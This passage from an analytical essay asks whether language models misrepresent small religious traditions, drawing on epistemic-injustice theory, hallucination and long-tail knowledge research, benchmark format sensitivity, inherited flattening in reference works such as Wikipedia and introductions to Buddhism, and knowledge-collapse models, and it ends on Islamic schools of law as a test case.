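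Religious freedom doesn't help much either, according to Abiri and Towfigh. It lets minorities run their own institutions, and a religious school can choose its own books. But the school can't train its own large model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If it adopts an AI-assisted curriculum, it also imports what they describe as a secular and Western default. They conclude that regulation should cover how companies build models, including the training data and tuning methods.

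*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that remove undesirable text before training and three guardrails that suppress undesirable output afterwards. The systems flagged mentions of marginalised groups too often, particularly transgender people, women and Central Americans. Somebody chose each filter and could replace it, so there is more to challenge than is sometimes claimed. The audit covered gender and region of origin, but researchers could run the same test with the names of religions.

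The default is also probably less fixed than Abiri and Towfigh suggest, since models often give the local answer once the question states the context. They themselves cite research that connects a large model to smaller ones trained on particular communities' knowledge, which is in tension with their claim that building this infrastructure is "permanently beyond the reach" of those communities.

### Can a model be prejudiced?

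*Equity Bias* (2026) says that AI systems "commit testimonial and hermeneutical injustice". *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), a study of Bengali, refers to "the models' testimonial injustice" when models give lower scores to sentences that mention a particular religion. Taken literally, both statements conflict with Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice, which requires a prejudiced hearer and excludes innocent mistakes about somebody's credibility. A model has no attitude towards the priest, so it doesn't meet that requirement.

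Mollema replies that AI systems have limited, artificial agency, which makes them "quasi-knowers" even though they lack intentions. This doesn't answer the objection, because something can act without being prejudiced.

Looking for the prejudice in people is more promising. Kay and colleagues say that testimonial injustice through an algorithm requires a credibility excess, meaning that people believe the machine over the person it discredits. A reader who trusts a chatbot's account of Sarna over a priest's gives the priest too little credit. But she may do so because computers impress her, and she would then have trusted the chatbot over a bishop too. Fricker's condition would be met if readers sided with the chatbot against village priests more readily than against equally reliable bishops, which an experiment could test.

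Prejudice could also enter through the raters in preference tuning. *Epistemic Injustice in Philosophy* (2021) distinguishes identity-based from content-based testimonial injustice, and describes how people can come to associate a whole discourse with a social identity, so that prejudice affects how they judge its content. If raters marked down an accurate account of grove worship because it sounded primitive to them, they would fit this description, and tuning would carry their prejudice into the model's answers.

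Developers might be at fault in a different way. Kay and colleagues apply Pohlhaus's idea to the people who create and oversee AI, who may leave a misinterpretation in place even after seeing evidence of it. This charge doesn't require the model to have a mind, but it depends on what the developers knew and what they did about it, which nobody can determine from the model's answers.

The objection applies least to hermeneutical injustice, because a society can exclude a group from shaping its concepts without any individual being prejudiced. In *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, Dogkas holds that language models have no moral beliefs and only reflect an average of human norms, yet he still warns of a hermeneutical injustice. But this answer makes the model one of many contributors to the gap in shared concepts, along with schools, newspapers and census forms.

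### Is being wrong enough?

Every reference work contains mistakes, and the word "injustice" would lose its meaning if it covered all of them. Most accounts therefore require a pattern tied to social power. Mollema thinks there can be exceptions. In his example, A truthfully says that she has done the dishes, and B dismisses this because of a prejudice that A never cleans up after herself, though no wider oppression is involved. But this example is an injustice only because of the prejudice, and without it B would just be mistaken. A chatbot's isolated error about a small sect has neither a prejudice nor a pattern behind it.

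Liu and colleagues' definition includes the pattern, because it requires background conditions that the output helps to reproduce. Under this definition, two similar errors can differ morally. A chatbot misleads its readers whether it misstates a Catholic rule on fasting or a Sarna rite. But followers of Sarna have long campaigned for their own code in India's census, and they have a difficulty getting official recognition as a religion that Catholics do not have to a comparable degree. An answer that makes Sarna practice look like folklore adds to that difficulty.

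Power also varies from place to place. Ibadis are a tiny minority of the world's Muslims, but in Oman the ruling family is Ibadi. If a chatbot gives a Sunni ruling under the Ibadi name, an Ibadi in Muscat can easily consult a state-backed authority of his own school. An Ibadi in Algeria, where most people follow the Maliki school, has fewer sources to consult. Because the chatbot makes the same error in both countries, testing the model alone can't settle how unjust the error is.

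### Followers, scholars and readers

Many followers of a small tradition will never see what a chatbot writes about them, but it may still affect them through the teachers, neighbours and officials who do read it. Younger followers who ask a chatbot about their own rites also risk learning their religion in somebody else's terms, the outcome that worries Mollema.

A tradition's scholars complain instead that the answer doesn't reflect their published account, which may even be in the training text. This is close to Dotson's contributory injustice, provided that someone could have used their account and refused to. Mollema adds that models often use people's work without crediting them. Scholars who expect audiences to side with the chatbot might also stop explaining themselves, which Dotson calls testimonial smothering.

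The replacement also harms readers by leaving them with false or incomplete beliefs. Mollema discusses Martin Miragoli's idea of zetetic injustice, which wrongs people as inquirers. One cause is treating information as relevant only because it is statistically dominant. A student who asks about inheritance in Islamic law and gets one school's rules, with no hint that other schools exist, loses a line of inquiry she didn't know about. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) also focus on what readers are owed, arguing in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that relying on an answer is warranted only if the system shows the limits of its competence, lets users inspect and contest what it says, and treats users and affected communities as legitimate knowers. Their argument doesn't require attributing beliefs or intentions to the model.

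It matters which group is said to be wronged, because some traditions have no living followers. The Ajivikas, an ancient Indian school, died out centuries ago, and nearly everything known about them comes from their Buddhist and Jain opponents. If a model presents the opponents' version as fact, it misleads readers and may frustrate a few specialists, but no followers remain for it to wrong.

### The findings the argument needs

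The full charge is that models wrong minority traditions by replacing their accounts. Supporting it requires evidence of three things. The first, and the only one benchmarks can supply, is that models make directional errors or give default answers that omit a tradition when it is relevant. The second is that the traditions affected are the ones with less social power, not just the ones with less text. The third is that readers or raters discount a tradition out of prejudice, that developers knew of the errors and ignored them, or that society had already shut the group out of shaping shared concepts.

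If a model made more errors about some traditions than others, but those errors didn't lean toward any particular school's doctrine, they would support a weaker charge. Bella and colleagues' definition of bias requires only uneven performance, and *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* treats the mismatch between a language's vitality among its speakers and its digital representation as a direct source of hermeneutical injustice. If a model is 85% accurate about A and 60% about D, and its developers could have narrowed the gap with little effort but never tested D, then D's followers have a fair complaint. But their complaint is that they get a worse service, not that another school's doctrine has replaced their own.

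Even random error, which seems the most innocent kind because it affects every tradition alike, can come to disadvantage groups that are less able to get errors corrected. Suppose a model starts out wrong about 40 of tradition A's 100 rulings and 40 of tradition D's 100. A has universities and a press office, and gets 30 of the errors about it fixed within a year, while D gets two fixed. The model is now wrong about 10 of A's rulings and 38 of D's, although nothing in its training favoured A.

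D's followers might have a grievance even before that gap opens. If they report errors and the company never reads the reports, it shuts them out of a process they could contribute to. Christopher Hookway calls this participatory injustice, and it doesn't depend on which wrong answers the model gave. An investigator would need records of who asked for corrections and how the company responded to show it, and accuracy tests don't provide those.

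## The case that the errors are noise or artefacts of measurement

Both arguments so far depend on models' errors about small traditions leaning towards larger ones. Sceptics doubt that they do, for two reasons, either of which could be right without the other. They think that a model with little information about a tradition produces guesses that are wrong in no particular direction, and they suspect that the wording or scoring of the test produces any lean that researchers report.

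### Why rare facts produce errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model would make mistakes even if its training text contained none. The argument concerns facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next one. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

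The training text gives an estimate of how often this should happen. Suppose it contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Removing one statement at random then has a 20% chance of removing that birthday from the text entirely. A new statement from the same kind of source therefore has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the model has never seen. A model that matches the statistics of its text will produce unfamiliar birthdays about that often. Nearly all of them will be wrong, because only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person.

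Kalai and colleagues prove a more exact version, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and is usually small after the first stage of training. If s is 20%, w is 364 and N is 100 million, the middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. The model's error rate must then be at least 18% minus δ.

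The formula is much weaker for doctrine. If a question has four possible rulings, w is 3 and 2/w is 67%, so the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The same reasoning still gives a rough estimate. A model that has never seen 20% of the rulings has to guess at them, and if it guesses evenly among the four options, it will be wrong three times in four, for an overall error rate of 15%.

The proof covers base models only. After tuning, a model could answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think models often guess instead because developers compete on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a made-up ruling about a small school would score no lower than "I don't know", and it would score higher if it happened to be right.

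### Why this predicts unequal error

Models do worse on facts that are rare in their training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% right when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that those questions were not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model after deleting the documents behind some of the questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents, so the amount of relevant text probably affects accuracy.

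The sceptics' theory explains errors about small traditions without prejudice or favouritism, but it predicts unequal error rates, whereas noise in the strict sense would affect every tradition equally often. Suppose 5% of the statements about school A's rulings are the only mention of the ruling they describe, compared with 40% for school D. If the model guesses evenly among four possible rulings in those cases, it gets about 4% of A's rulings wrong and 30% of D's. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, suggested that the bound could explain why models invent some types of fact more often than others.

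Models trained on different collections of text would tend to contain little information about the same traditions. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large collections and found that the same facts tended to be rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

Newer models store far more facts, but they don't always recall them. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model like BLOOM would need a quintillion parameters to match people on rare facts, an estimate that now looks too high. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested. But they failed to recall 26% to 34% when answering directly, and 11% to 12% even when they reasoned first. Less popular facts were harder to recall, so error rates can remain unequal even after a model has stored the facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language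 Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also describes failures on specialist and cultural knowledge that have persisted as models grew.

### Why guesses about doctrine may not scatter

The sceptics' argument is least convincing when it assumes that the guesses scatter. Kalai and colleagues' proof treats each correct answer as drawn at random, independently of the others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restricts the theory to facts that follow from no rule, such as the year *The Shining* was published.

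Related religious schools share scriptures and methods, and they agree on many rulings. Suppose school D agrees with school A on 70% of questions. A model that doesn't know D's rulings will be right 70% of the time if it always gives A's, but only 25% of the time if it picks at random from four options. Always giving A's ruling therefore produces fewer errors, but every error attributes A's ruling to D.

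Zhang and colleagues' experiments on overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rare one, also predict that errors will lean towards the common case. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) measures overshadowing as the share of questions about the rarer case that get the common case's answer. For the imaginary school D in the opening table, that share would be 14% if the errors were noise and 34% if they were directional.

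The bound also does not cover mistakes that models copy from their training text, such as an opponent's version of a small school's teaching. Kalai and colleagues treat these separately, as "garbage in, garbage out".

### Tests that change with the format

Sceptics also argue that the errors are artefacts of how researchers test models. Their main evidence is *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 opinion questions from surveys of people in 15 countries. They varied the order of the answer options and whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text, neither of which changes what a question means. A typical question, on how important religion is in your life, listed "Very important" first in one version and "Not at all important"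 first in another.

With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. The questions had four options, so each step was worth 0.33, and a model could reach 0.114 by moving one step in the same direction on about 62 of the 180 questions. A model that tended to pick the first option would look devout in one version and secular in the other, and a researcher who ran only one version might well report this tendency as a cultural lean.

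Indirect questions didn't solve the problem. Khan and colleagues had the models judge 600 pairs of job application letters, with each pair rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They varied the rating scale, the role the model played, whether it compared the letters or rated them separately, and whether it had to give reasons. They tested each of these four changes on six dimensions of culture, and in 13 of the 24 combinations the change shifted the ratings by an amount that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

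Telling a model whose views to represent also worked badly. One prompt, taken from earlier research, asked for the answers of a typical person from a given country. With it, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that software had optimised using real survey answers, the ratio was 1.94. So another country's answers were usually a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to imitate it. The ratios probably exaggerate the failure, because national figures lie close together when they summarise many people, and a single typical citizen's answers might also be some way from them. Still, a test that tells a model to answer as a Jain may measure its role-playing more than its knowledge of Jainism.

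Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. When they asked GPT-4o whose life to save, on a scale with no midpoint, it favoured some of the 11 countries over others. When they added "No preference" to the scale, it chose that option every time. A test on religion could go wrong in the same way. If researchers ask whether an act breaks the fast and allow only "yes" or "no", a model has to side with one of the schools even if it would otherwise have said that they differ.

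However, a model may have a preference even when its output states that it has none. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined cases in which models' outputs described their choices as random. On StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, 12 models' supposedly random choices went one way between 59% and 82% of the time, instead of the expected 50%. Users sometimes also force a choice by asking for a one-word ruling, which in effect removes the neutral option.

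Other settings matter as much as the answer options. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and the software sampled its words, the mean squared difference between its answers and Americans' was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When the software always took the most likely word, the difference was 0.188. The largest gap between any two countries he compared, Germany and Iran, was 0.069. Researchers often choose the most-likely-word setting because it makes results repeatable, but it can make a model look far more foreign than its users would find it.

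### Can unstable answers still lean?

Unstable answers can still lean in one direction on average. Suppose a tester asks for one of D's rulings in ten different wordings and gets A's ruling six times, D's twice, and B's and C's once each. A tester who used only one wording could report any of the four, but six of the eight wrong answers give A's ruling.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found both instability and a lean. They put ten questions about values to 12 models, with 30 versions of the instructions that varied the tone and the description of the person answering. For each model and question they calculated a ratio:

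noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio was above 1. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one under 25 of 29 other wordings. But ten of the models, four of them Chinese, answered enough questions for Nguyen and Ahmad to place them on a map of world values. With neutral wording, all ten fell in the half that emphasises self-expression, which is consistent with earlier studies that found a Western lean.

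These results are compatible because the ratio compares noise with the differences between models, not with the distance between models and people. Suppose every model gives about 9 on a ten-point scale where people average 5. If the models differ from each other by 0.2 and the noise is 0.5, the ratio is 2.5 and the question fails the test, but all the models are still about four points too high. A high ratio means researchers can't reliably tell the models apart, but the models may still share a large bias.

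Two other studies also found patterns that persisted when prompts were reworded. *ChronoCulture* (2026) used a Llama model to predict survey answers from different years, and rewording the instructions changed individual predictions but not the main trends. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models about converting from one religion to another, and the models' overall preferences among religions persisted across phrasings.

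Khan and colleagues don't rule out a lean. They write that their work "should not be understood as showing" that evaluations of cultural alignment are "fundamentally invalid". The models they tested are now several generations old, but some newer ones are still unstable. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, found that reversing the options changed scores by only about 0.03 on average, whereas *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found a shift of about 0.20 in a small model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinions, and reversing the options usually reversed the direction in which the training seemed to have moved them. Some of what looks like sensitivity to wording is ordinary randomness. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), answers to two equivalent wordings of a question disagreed 7% of the time, but answers also disagreed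 about 4% of the time when the same wording was used twice.

A more basic limit is that Khan and colleagues measured opinions, and a model has no correct answer to how important religion is in its life. The type of question seems to matter. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording moved scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3%, but decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5%. Scholars can check an answer about what a school teaches, although tests on the Islamic schools of law have so far given contradictory results. A model that knows a ruling well will presumably give it however the options are arranged. Format probably matters most when the model is unsure, which would make scores for small traditions less reliable than scores for large ones.

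Scoring can also record errors that the model did not make. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring rules that marked correct answers as wrong, and that results became more stable when another model judged the answers. The same problem could easily affect religious terms. A scorer that expects *makruh*, an Islamic term for an act that is discouraged but not forbidden, might reject "disliked". Small traditions could be affected more, since their terms often have no settled English spelling, and a test would then report unequal error that was partly caused by its scoring.

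Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the Western lean also comes partly from their test, because it had only ten questions, all in English. An earlier study, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reduces that worry somewhat. It gave ten models a different questionnaire, with 24 items, in 20 languages, and told each model to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The averages for all the countries bunched together near the middle of the scale, although the countries' real averages are much further apart.

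That pattern alone doesn't refute the sceptics, because the questionnaire calculates its scores by subtracting some answers from others. A model that answered haphazardly would therefore also score near the middle for every country. The models' closer match to the United States is stronger evidence against the sceptics, since haphazard answers would not have produced it. Sukiennik and colleagues divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error about that country, so a higher number means a better match. The United States scored 1.99, Germany came next with 1.13, and Bangladesh was last with 0.59. The scores correlated strongly with how much web content exists in each country's main language, but the United States accounts for much of that correlation. For the other 19 countries, the models' errors mostly grew with the country's distance from the average, as they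 would if the models gave nearly the same answers for all of them.

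## The case that models only repeat the flattening found in reference works

Unlike the sceptics, people who hold the fourth position think that accounts of small traditions lean towards larger ones, but they think this lean is much older than language models. Scholars of religion have complained for decades that textbooks use one religion as the template for describing all the others. A model that learned from those textbooks would do the same even if its training added no further distortion.

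### Where the older accounts came from

Textbooks have long presented the same five "world religions" that OpenAI counted: Islam, Christianity, Hinduism, Judaism and Buddhism. The list omits Sikhism, although there are more Sikhs than Jews. In 1915 the sociologist Max Weber drew up a different list, which included Confucianism and left out Judaism.

Tomoko Masuzawa's 2005 book traced the idea of world religions to modern European scholarship. According to Chicago Reference's *The Invention of World Religions*, she shows how new classifications of language and race led Europeans to treat Buddhism and Islam as opposites, one "Aryan" and the other "Semitic". These labels give each religion a single essence, and "Semitic" fits Islam poorly, since most Muslims speak non-Semitic languages such as Indonesian, Bengali or Persian. Nineteenth-century Christian supremacists had openly ranked religions.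 Eden's *Invention Of World Religions* adds that the theologian Ernst Troeltsch later adopted the more even-handed language of "world religions" and used it to reclaim a universal destiny for European modernity.

The definition of religion may be just as selective as the list. In *The Construction of Religion as an Anthropological Category*, Asad (1993) criticises the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's definition of a religion as a system of symbols that gives people lasting moods and motivations through a conception of how the world is ordered. Asad calls Geertz's treatment of belief "a modern, privatized Christian one" because it puts a state of mind ahead of activity in the world. Learned Christians of the twelfth century would not have put a state of mind first, because their belief rested on knowing such things as canon law, the rules of religious orders and the locations of shrines. A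 summary that inherited the modern view would open with what followers believe and treat their rites as an expression of it, as the official in the Sarna example did.

Richard King made a related argument about India in 1999. *Mapping Hinduism* quotes his claim that "Hinduism" is a Western construct that scholars built by looking for the religion in texts. They ignored oral and popular practice, or took it as evidence that Hindus had sunk into superstition. Heinrich von Stietencron argues that the independence movement then adopted the idea of a single Hindu religion because India had no common language or earlier political unity to appeal to. A summary that kept this focus on texts would quote the Vedas and say little about a village goddess.

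*Mapping Hinduism* accepts that the concept is Western but disputes much of the rest. The seventeenth-century missionary Roberto de Nobili wrote that Indians shared one way of life but had many religions. The missionary Bartholomäus Ziegenbalg described two main religions in south India, one devoted to Shiva and the other to Vishnu. French Jesuits were the first to use a unified concept routinely, in the early eighteenth century, and even they paid attention to diversity. David Lorenzen goes further and denies that Europeans invented Hinduism at all. By contrast, Truschke (2023), in *Hindu*, traces the word over 2,500 years and finds that its religious meaning is quite new.

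*Mapping Hinduism* cites the historian Bayly, who says that popular books about India often failed to pass on the fairly complex understanding held by the men who governed it. If he is right, part of the flattening happened when writers adapted specialist knowledge for general readers, which people now also ask chatbots to do.

### An introduction to Buddhism and what it leaves out

Buddhists themselves did some of the flattening. In *The Making of Buddhist Modernism* (2008), David McMahan describes Asian revival movements that resisted Christian missionaries but absorbed some of the missionaries' assumptions. Tricycle's *The Making of Buddhist Modernism* explains that these movements played down ritual, hierarchy and supernatural events in favour of individual experience and doctrines compatible with science. Murphy (2010), in *A Review of The Making of Buddhist Modernism*, asks why people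 now associate Buddhism with meditation and tolerance instead of temple worship or the cult of ancestors.

*What the Buddha Taught* (1959), by the Sri Lankan monk Walpola Rahula, is one of the best-known introductions and serves the same purpose as an encyclopaedia entry, at greater length. *My notes from McMahan, The Making of Buddhist Modernism* (2019), a reader's outline of McMahan's book, records McMahan's criticism of Rahula's chapter on the Buddhist attitude of mind. The chapter stresses freedom of thought, self-reliance and an invitation to "come and see" instead of "come and believe". McMahan thinks this depends on a very selective reading that leaves out miracles, magic, heavens, hells and merit (the benefit that good deeds bring in this life and later ones). He adds that a focus on elite literature hides ritual, devotion and exorcism, which are more central to Buddhists' lives than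 abstract doctrine.

The table applies this contrast to Buddhism in Sri Lanka, with some well-known local details.

| Kind of flattening | What a short account might say | What a specialist would add |
|---|---|---|
| Scripture over practice | The Buddha told people to test his teaching for themselves | Families give food to monks to earn merit, often for dead relatives |
| Creed over ritual | Buddhists accept four truths about suffering | Monks chant protective texts, and other specialists perform exorcisms |
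| Reformers over local lineages | Buddhism is rational and agrees with science | Monks belong to separate fraternities, one of which has traditionally ordained only members of the highest caste |
| One essence per religion | Buddhism is a path of meditation | Many lay people seldom meditate, and many visit the shrines of gods |

The middle column would mislead a reader who took it as a description of what Buddhists in Sri Lanka do, though nothing in it is plainly false. Rahula has a fair defence, because his book, as its title says, is about what the Buddha taught. Whether a chatbot distorts the tradition by following him depends on whether the user asked about the Buddha's teaching or about what Buddhists in Sri Lanka do.

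Even "meditation" has a narrower meaning than it appears to. Reading Religion's *Rethinking Meditation* describes a later book by McMahan, which argues that modern practice has filtered out most forms of Buddhist meditation, leaving a "Standard Version". Renger (2024), in *Rethinking Meditation*, calls the book an extension of McMahan's earlier analysis. A model that describes only mindfulness of breathing would be repeating a selection that people made before the model existed.

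### What Wikipedia passes on

Wikipedia is a likely source of the flattening in models because developers commonly include it in training text. Under its rules, editors should cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. They can leave the view of a very small minority out of a general article, though it may have an article of its own. The rules also forbid original research, so an editor who has attended a Sarna festival every year can't describe it from memory. If nobody has published a good account, she has little to cite. Even careful editors therefore pass on the imbalance in the published sources.

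The smaller language editions only partly make up for this. Many Santals follow Sarna, and the Santali edition, which opened in 2018, has thousands of articles, compared with about seven million in English. Article counts can also be misleading. A computer program wrote most of the millions of articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. In 2020, people discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large share of the Scots edition. There seems to be little systematic research on how well any edition covers small religions, so nobody can say how much of a model's ignorance about them comes from Wikipedia.

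### How to tell inheritance from added distortion

A tester can separate the two by comparing a model's summary with the reference works it probably learned from, as well as with a specialist account. Suppose specialists list 20 points that a good account of a tradition should contain. Write R for the share of these points that the reference works include and M for the share in the model's answer. Then

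share missing from the answer = (1 − R) + (R − M)

The first term is the inherited loss and the second is the loss the model added. If the reference works contain eight of the 20 points and the model's answer contains five, 15 points are missing. The reference works already lacked 12 of those, and the model dropped the other three. If the model's answer also contains eight, it has added no loss. If it contains 11, the second term is negative because the model has restored points that the reference works left out.

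The totals can hide substitutions, so the tester should also record which points appear. A model might drop three points about ritual and add three about doctrine, leaving M unchanged and the account more lopsided. A 200-word answer will also contain less than a 6,000-word article simply because it is shorter. For a fair comparison, the tester could use the article's opening section or ask people to shorten the article to the same length. The tester should also use versions of the article from before late 2022, because editors may have drawn on chatbots since then. If a model matches a recent article, the editors could have copied from the model. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles.

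The two explanations also lead to different predictions about how models cover disagreements. If the sources give a minority view 20% of their space, a model that only inherits their balance should give it about 20%. If favoring the likeliest answers and preference tuning add to the flattening, the model should give the view less space, and perhaps none in a short answer. The two explanations can therefore be tested by checking whether models consistently drop views that the reference works report.

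No published study appears to have run this comparison on a religion, or to have scored AI text for the four kinds of flattening in the table. Researchers have tested image generators with prompts such as "religious person", but they checked which religion appeared, not whether the pictures favoured creed over ritual. In the nearest evidence, Wright and colleagues found that models' claims often matched English Wikipedia more closely than local editions. This is consistent with models inheriting the flattening, but it doesn't rule out that they add to it, because a summary can resemble an article while leaving out its minority views.

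Models have presumably also learned from the widely discussed work of Asad, King and McMahan. A chatbot can probably explain Buddhist modernism when asked about it, yet still give the modernist account to someone who asks only what Buddhists believe.

### Why repetition could matter anyway

Even if the comparison showed that models add no flattening of their own, critics could reply that a chatbot spreads an old simplification further than a textbook does. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that AI search summaries and chatbots are becoming easier to use than alternatives such as libraries. It says that if a few models become the main way people get information, a few dominant institutions, many of them private companies, will again have the power to decide which knowledge circulates. This partly supports the fourth position, since publishers and broadcasters once had similar power.

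A model's account can also spread through people who never quote the model. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT to list the best films ever made and then writes her own article. An AI-text detector would not flag the article, even though its substance is the model's answer. A travel writer describing a grove festival could do the same, and his article might later turn up in another model's search results. *RAG Collapse* acknowledges that something similar happens without AI when writers all rely on Google's top results, but says AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

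### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, offers a more formal version of the reply. He asks whether easy access to mainstream views could leave a society knowing less, even if people remain free to look elsewhere. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth seeking. Under this definition, knowledge can collapse even while books survive in archives, if no one thinks they are worth the trip.

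The model represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve with common views in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose among three options. They can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, like someone who reads the original books. They can also pay less for an AI sample, which comes from the same curve with its tails cut off, or do nothing. The 100 most recent samples form public knowledge. A person's reward depends on how far their sample moves public knowledge towards the truth, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable when others neglect it. People have to estimate this value from earlier rounds.

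Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge, p, and the truth, q, with the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √( ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

The distance between the two curves is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the default version, AI samples stop at 0.75 standard deviations from the mean, which excludes roughly the outer two fifths of the curve. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and uses existing public knowledge to estimate how wide the true distribution is.

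After nine generations, the distance between public beliefs and the truth is 0.09 if AI costs as much as full research, 0.22 if AI is 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if it is 50% cheaper. Peterson's main result is that the modest 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount. He says the 50% discount leaves them 3.2 times as far, although the distances he gives imply more than four times.

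Peterson's simulations show that these numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the AI covers views out to two standard deviations, which is about 95% of the curve, the harm is minimal. If people quickly learn what rare knowledge is worth, they seek it out and offset much of the discount. Without new generations, public knowledge loses some of its tails but doesn't keep getting worse. The collapse happens because each generation mistakes a narrowed range for the full one. If every generation passed on a range 10% narrower than it received, 39% of the original range would remain after nine generations.

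Peterson says the curve is only a metaphor, and it fits small traditions imperfectly. It places rare views at the extremes, but a small school of law may well take a middle position between two large ones. The people in his model also gain by adding to public knowledge. A believer who wants to perform a rite correctly has a different reason to consult a priest, and might keep going to him however cheap the chatbot becomes.

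A newer model makes that last question central. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar suppose that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. AI advice replaces the private effort and the public contribution disappears with it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the mechanism to one line:

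next period's knowledge = (1 − δ) × current knowledge + λ × average effort

δ is the rate at which shared knowledge decays, and λ is how much knowledge each unit of effort adds. The stock settles where additions equal losses, at λ × effort ÷ δ, so a lasting 30% fall in effort eventually means 30% less shared knowledge. The loss can be larger if people cut their effort further once there is less shared knowledge to build on. Kallel and El Louadi stress that collapse requires people to cut their effort sharply as AI improves, and that the original paper doesn't estimate how sharply they do.

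The best evidence they cite comes from programming. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public help site, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working problems out, or they may have moved the same reasoning into private chats. The corresponding measurement for religion would be whether people who ask a chatbot about a rite now consult a priest or a specialist book less often.

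## Do the errors favour one tradition? The Islamic schools of law

Islamic law is a good way to test whether models' errors favour larger traditions, because its schools answer many of the same questions differently and reference books record each school's answer. Researchers have built at least three sets of test questions about Islamic law.

### One question, several valid answers

A school of law (*madhhab*) is a tradition of jurists who share a method for deriving rulings from the Qur'an and from hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did). Sunni Muslims, the large majority, recognise four schools as equally valid. The Hanafi school has the most followers and is the main school in Turkey, Central Asia and most of South Asia. The Maliki school is the main one in North and West Africa, and the Shafi'i school in Indonesia, Malaysia and East Africa. The Hanbali school, the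 smallest, is the main one in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Shi'i Muslims have their own schools, and the Ja'fari is by far the largest.

Muslims normally pray over the dead before burial, but the schools disagree about whether to hold this prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet held it for the Negus, the king of Abyssinia. Abu Hanifa and Malik, after whom two of the schools are named, held that this was a privilege of the Prophet, so other Muslims shouldn't do it. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that two authentic hadith establish the prayer for everyone, and that anyone who calls it a privilege needs evidence.

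Suppose a tester asks a model for the Maliki ruling and gets the answer that Muslims should hold the prayer. This is wrong, but it is the ruling of both the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools, so the tester can't tell which of them replaced the Maliki. Nor can the tester use this question to detect a lean towards the Hanafi school. Hanafis and Malikis agree here, so a model that gave Hanafi rulings under every school's name would answer correctly. Anyone who counts how often one school's rulings replace another's therefore has to allow for how often each pair of schools agrees.

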